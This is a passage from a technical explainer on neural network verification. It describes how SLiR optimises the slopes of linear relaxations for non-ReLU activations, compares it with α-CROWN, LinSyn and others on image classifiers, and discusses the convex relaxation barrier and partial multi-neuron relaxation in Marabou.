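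α-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues presented in 2021, optimises the lines' own parameters. For a ReLU whose pre-activation can take either sign, the lower line αx is sound for every α between 0 and 1. Gradient descent can therefore change α for every neuron without any new proof of soundness. α,β-CROWN builds on this method.

No such simple range is available for GELU or Mish. LinSyn and SOL can find a good line, but they would have to repeat their search or proof whenever the slope changed. One pass of LinSyn on a GELU network took 1,345 seconds, so 40 passes would take about 15 hours.

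### SLiR: any slope, with the intercept computed to fit

Kern and colleagues remove this obstacle in SLiR (Shifting-based Linear Relaxations). SLiR lets the slope m of each upper line vary freely and pairs it with the smallest sound intercept for that slope, b(m), which is the maximum of f(x) − mx over [l, u]. For lower lines it uses the minimum. SLiR must still compute these intercepts quickly, because it needs them for every neuron at every gradient step.

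The difference f(x) − mx can peak only at an end of the interval, at a corner or jump of f, or where f′(x) = m. For many functions, a formula gives all these points exactly. For tanh, the solutions of f′(x) = m are artanh(±√(1 − m)). For ELU with α = 1, the candidates are 0 and ln m. The sine has infinitely many candidates on the real line, but if m is not zero, successive peaks of sin x − mx either keep rising or keep falling, so the program needs to check only the last or the first peak in the interval.

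GELU, Swish and Mish have no convenient formula for these points, so SLiR replaces each function f with a piecewise-linear function that is never below f.

1. Take a range that covers the pre-activation intervals of all neurons in the layer, and cut it into segments. On each segment, replace f with its chord. The program makes each segment about as long as it can while keeping the estimated error within 10⁻⁴.
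2. On each segment, compute a proven limit on how far f rises above the chord, and lift the chord by that amount. Neighbouring pieces need not meet, because soundness only requires each of them to be above f.
3. To find b(m), compare the pieces that overlap [l, u]. On each piece the difference from mx is a straight line, so its maximum is at the right end if the piece is steeper than m and at the left end otherwise.

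SLiR carries out the first two steps once, before gradient descent starts, and only the third depends on m. Near zero, where GELU curves most, a chord with an error of 10⁻⁴ can be about 0.03 long, so a range of width 8 needs at most about 250 segments. The intercept is at most about 0.0002 too high if the proofs in step 2 reach their own tolerance of 10⁻⁴. The number of proofs depends on the width of the range, not the number of neurons, which helps in large layers.

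Step 2 uses a method that Piyavskii published in 1972. It needs a Lipschitz constant L for the violation v on a segment. From each sampled point on the graph of v, the method draws a line of slope L to the right and one of slope −L to the left. Lines from neighbouring points meet in a peak, and together they form a sawtooth that is nowhere below v. The method then evaluates v under the highest peak, replaces that tooth with two, one on each side of the new point, and repeats. At every stage, the height of the highest peak is a proven upper bound on v.

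Kern and colleagues tighten the sawtooth by letting L vary across the range and by using the known slope of the chord. If f has Lipschitz constant L and the chord has slope γ > 0, the violation can fall at a rate of L + γ but rise only at L − γ.

For the sigmoid's four-sample line, this lowers the first peak between the samples at 0 and 2 from 0.440 to 0.105, much closer to the true maximum of 0.041.

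Every slope gives a sound line, but some slopes are never worth using. On [−2, 2], the slope of the sigmoid's concave envelope falls from 0.204 to 0.105. A line of slope 0.25 touches the curve only at the left end, and reducing its slope to 0.204 while keeping that point fixed lowers the line everywhere else. Likewise, a line with slope below 0.105 is worse than the tangent at the right end.

SLiR estimates the range of useful slopes from the convex hull of points on the curve. An error in this estimate can make the lines looser but never unsound. It then writes each slope as

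m = m_min + (m_max − m_min)·s(θ),

where s is the sigmoid and θ can be any real number. However large a gradient step is, the slope stays in the useful range. Without these two measures, the bound in one of their tests became much worse after the first step.

SLiR first runs 100 steps of gradient descent to find slopes that make the area between each neuron's two lines small. Starting from those slopes, it then runs 20 steps to tighten the lower bounds on the network's outputs and 20 to tighten the upper bounds. Each step may narrow the pre-activation intervals, so SLiR recomputes the range of useful slopes after each one.

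The contact point helps determine which way to adjust the slope. If the line touches the curve at x*, raising its slope by a small δ lowers b(m) by about δx*. In the example y = s(z) − 0.1z, the area-optimal line touches at 1 and the bound peaks at z = 4, so raising the slope by δ raises the bound by about (4 − 1)δ. Gradient descent therefore lowers the slope and reaches the best bound at a slope of 0.1.

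### What slope optimisation gains

Kern and colleagues first tested functions whose critical points are given by formulas, using digit classifiers with six layers of 500 neurons. The table gives the number of images certified out of 100 tested and the total time.

| Method | Sigmoid | Tanh | ELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN, start | 27, 16 s | 10, 19 s | not supported |
| α-CROWN, optimised | 33, 3,185 s | 20, 3,579 s | not supported |
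| SLiR with envelope, start | 29, 257 s | 16, 541 s | 62, 352 s |
| SLiR with envelope, optimised | 31, 5,942 s | 21, 11,364 s | 64, 7,137 s |
| SLiR with exact points, start | 29, 205 s | 16, 201 s | 62, 200 s |
| SLiR with exact points, optimised | 33, 4,966 s | 21, 4,953 s | 64, 4,730 s |

SLiR starts with better lines, especially for tanh. On one interval, α-CROWN's starting pair for tanh encloses an area of 7.48, while SLiR's encloses 4.54. Optimisation removes almost all of this advantage, and α-CROWN finishes sooner. For functions that already have good hand-made lines, SLiR mainly saves programming work. It needs 154 lines of code for the functions both tools support, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN.

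The second test used the convolutional digit classifiers that Paulsen and Wang trained, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The top row is the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier could certify more. "Prepared lines" refers to Paulsen and Wang's method that learns its lines in advance.

| Digits | AtanSq | GELU | LiSHT | LogLog | Mish | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
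| No counterexample found | 88 | 92 | 95 | 85 | 92 | 86 |
| SOL | – | 73 | – | 24 | – | 76 |
| LinSyn | – | 72, 1,345 s | – | 23, 1,393 s | – | 76, 1,338 s |
| Prepared lines | 16, 138 s | 70, 183 s | 11, 114 s | – | 28, 140 s | 74, 115 s |
| α-CROWN, start | 1, 8 s | 64, 7 s | 0, 9 s | failed | 0, 45 s | 34, 10 s |
| α-CROWN, optimised | 3, 4,868 s | 70, 3,488 s | 9, 3,625 s | failed | 6, 16,172 s | 47, 3,959 s |
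| SLiR, start | 18, 958 s | 72, 647 s | 81, 950 s | 23, 308 s | 63, 857 s | 76, 567 s |
| SLiR, optimised | 25, 6,808 s | 75, 5,794 s | 86, 6,940 s | 32, 4,844 s | 66, 6,213 s | 76, 5,860 s |

Kern and colleagues copied all the SOL counts, both here and for colour images, from Biktairov and Deshmukh's paper and give no times for them. They ran the other tools themselves, but they replaced a software library in LinSyn, which may have affected its times.

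SLiR's starting lines, which are meant to minimise the area, certify nearly the same number of images as SOL and LinSyn. Optimising the slopes adds three certified images for GELU, nine for LogLog and none for Swish. Over all six networks, the total rises from 333 to 360, and the time rises from 4,287 to 36,459 seconds.

Good starting lines can matter more than optimisation. On GELU, SLiR certified 72 images before optimisation, while α-CROWN certified 70 after its own optimisation. The paper's figure of up to 7.8 times more verified properties matches the result on the LiSHT network, where SLiR certified 86 images and the prepared lines certified 11. Most of that difference was present before optimisation.

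On the colour images, with changes of up to 1/255, the gains are smaller still.

| Colour images | AtanSq | GELU | LiSHT | LogLog | Mish | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 59 | 60 | 56 | 39 | 60 | 61 |
| SOL | – | 20 | – | 27 | – | 24 |
| LinSyn | – | 20, 1,803 s | – | 27, 1,017 s | – | 23, 1,747 s |
| Prepared lines | 14, 214 s | 19, 263 s | 0, 185 s | – | 19, 222 s | 23, 182 s |
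| α-CROWN, optimised | 3, 29,602 s | 14, 19,465 s | 0, 17,899 s | failed | 1, 76,707 s | 5, 16,339 s |
| SLiR, start | 15, 785 s | 20, 466 s | 0, 953 s | 26, 173 s | 19, 462 s | 23, 434 s |
| SLiR, optimised | 16, 19,300 s | 21, 17,880 s | 0, 21,328 s | 28, 11,888 s | 20, 18,806 s | 23, 18,372 s |

Optimisation certifies five more images in total but takes about 33 times as long as using the starting lines unchanged. For Swish, SOL certified one more image than SLiR. Kern and colleagues suggest that the pre-activation intervals are narrower in these networks, leaving less choice of slope. A smooth curve has nearly the same slope throughout a short interval, so all useful lines are similar.

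They also switched off parts of SLiR on the digit networks. The table adds up their results over the six activation functions.

| Version of SLiR | Certified, start | Certified, optimised | Time, optimised (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 333 | 360 | 31,594 |
| Ordinary Piyavskii method | 331 | 356 | 34,925 |
| Only the chord's slope used | 333 | 359 | 37,181 |
| Only varying L used | 331 | 357 | 36,810 |
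| Wider range of slopes | 326 | 340 | 22,240 |
| Slopes adjusted without θ | 333 | 346 | 37,190 |

The improvements to the Piyavskii method account for only four images. Keeping the slopes in a useful range matters more. When slopes are adjusted directly, over a wider range, optimisation gains 13 images instead of 27, and on LogLog it gains one instead of nine. Direct adjustment is faster because SLiR no longer has to compute convex hulls. The full version took 36,459 seconds in the main comparison and 31,594 in this one, so small differences in time mean little.

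### What separate lines cannot express

Even with the best possible slopes, each line has to bound its own neuron's output for any values of the other neurons. An example is bounding h₁ + h₂, the sum of the outputs of two ReLU neurons with pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, where both inputs are between −1 and 1.

Each pre-activation ranges over [−2, 2], where the best upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, but the true maximum is 2. No other choice of lines can lower this bound of 3, because both pre-activations are 1 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and every sound upper line for the ReLU on this interval is at least 1.5 at z = 1.

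The lines are loose because they allow for z₁ = z₂ = 2, which no input produces. In fact |z₁| + |z₂| is never more than 2. Since the ReLU of z equals (z + |z|)/2, it follows that

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 1,

which is at most 2. This bound is exact at the maximum, but it involves both neurons, and no pair of separate sound lines adds up to it.

Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. In their experiments, even the best bounds possible when each neuron of a ReLU network is relaxed separately closed little of the gap between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could find.

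Bounds on several neurons at once can be tighter than the barrier allows, but there are many possible combinations of neurons, and each takes work to compute. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint bounds for only two or three neurons at a time. They score neurons with a rule adapted from GenBaB's rule for choosing which neuron to split, and pick the highest-scoring ones from a single layer.

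Each joint bound adds or subtracts the neurons' outputs and includes terms in their pre-activations. Two neurons give four combinations of signs, three give 20, and four would give 72. To tighten a joint bound, the program divides each neuron's range, for example at zero for a ReLU. It then computes the bound for every combination of parts and keeps the loosest, which is valid for all of them. Finally, it uses linear programs to tighten the limits on every neuron.

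Shmuel and Katz built this into the verifier Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness questions about small digit networks, with a time limit of 235 minutes each. They compared it with DeepPoly's lines and with a version that computes joint bounds for nearly all neurons. The table shows how many questions Marabou settled, by proof or counterexample.

| Activation functions | Questions | DeepPoly | Joint bounds for a few neurons | Joint bounds for nearly all neurons |
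|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear | 272 | 174 | 245 | 40 |
| Others | 72 | 28 | 56 | 54 |

(The paper's text gives 156 for DeepPoly in the first row, but the counts for the individual networks add up to 174.)

Part of the gain may come from the final linear programs and from slope optimisation, which the DeepPoly version lacks. The comparison also leaves out α-CROWN and SLiR. Most of the extra answers came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of questions settled rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. A version that computes joint bounds for nearly all neurons settled none of these questions in time. On a smaller network with products and a softmax, that version settled all 36 questions, while the selective one settled 29, but it took 6,485 seconds on average instead of 54.
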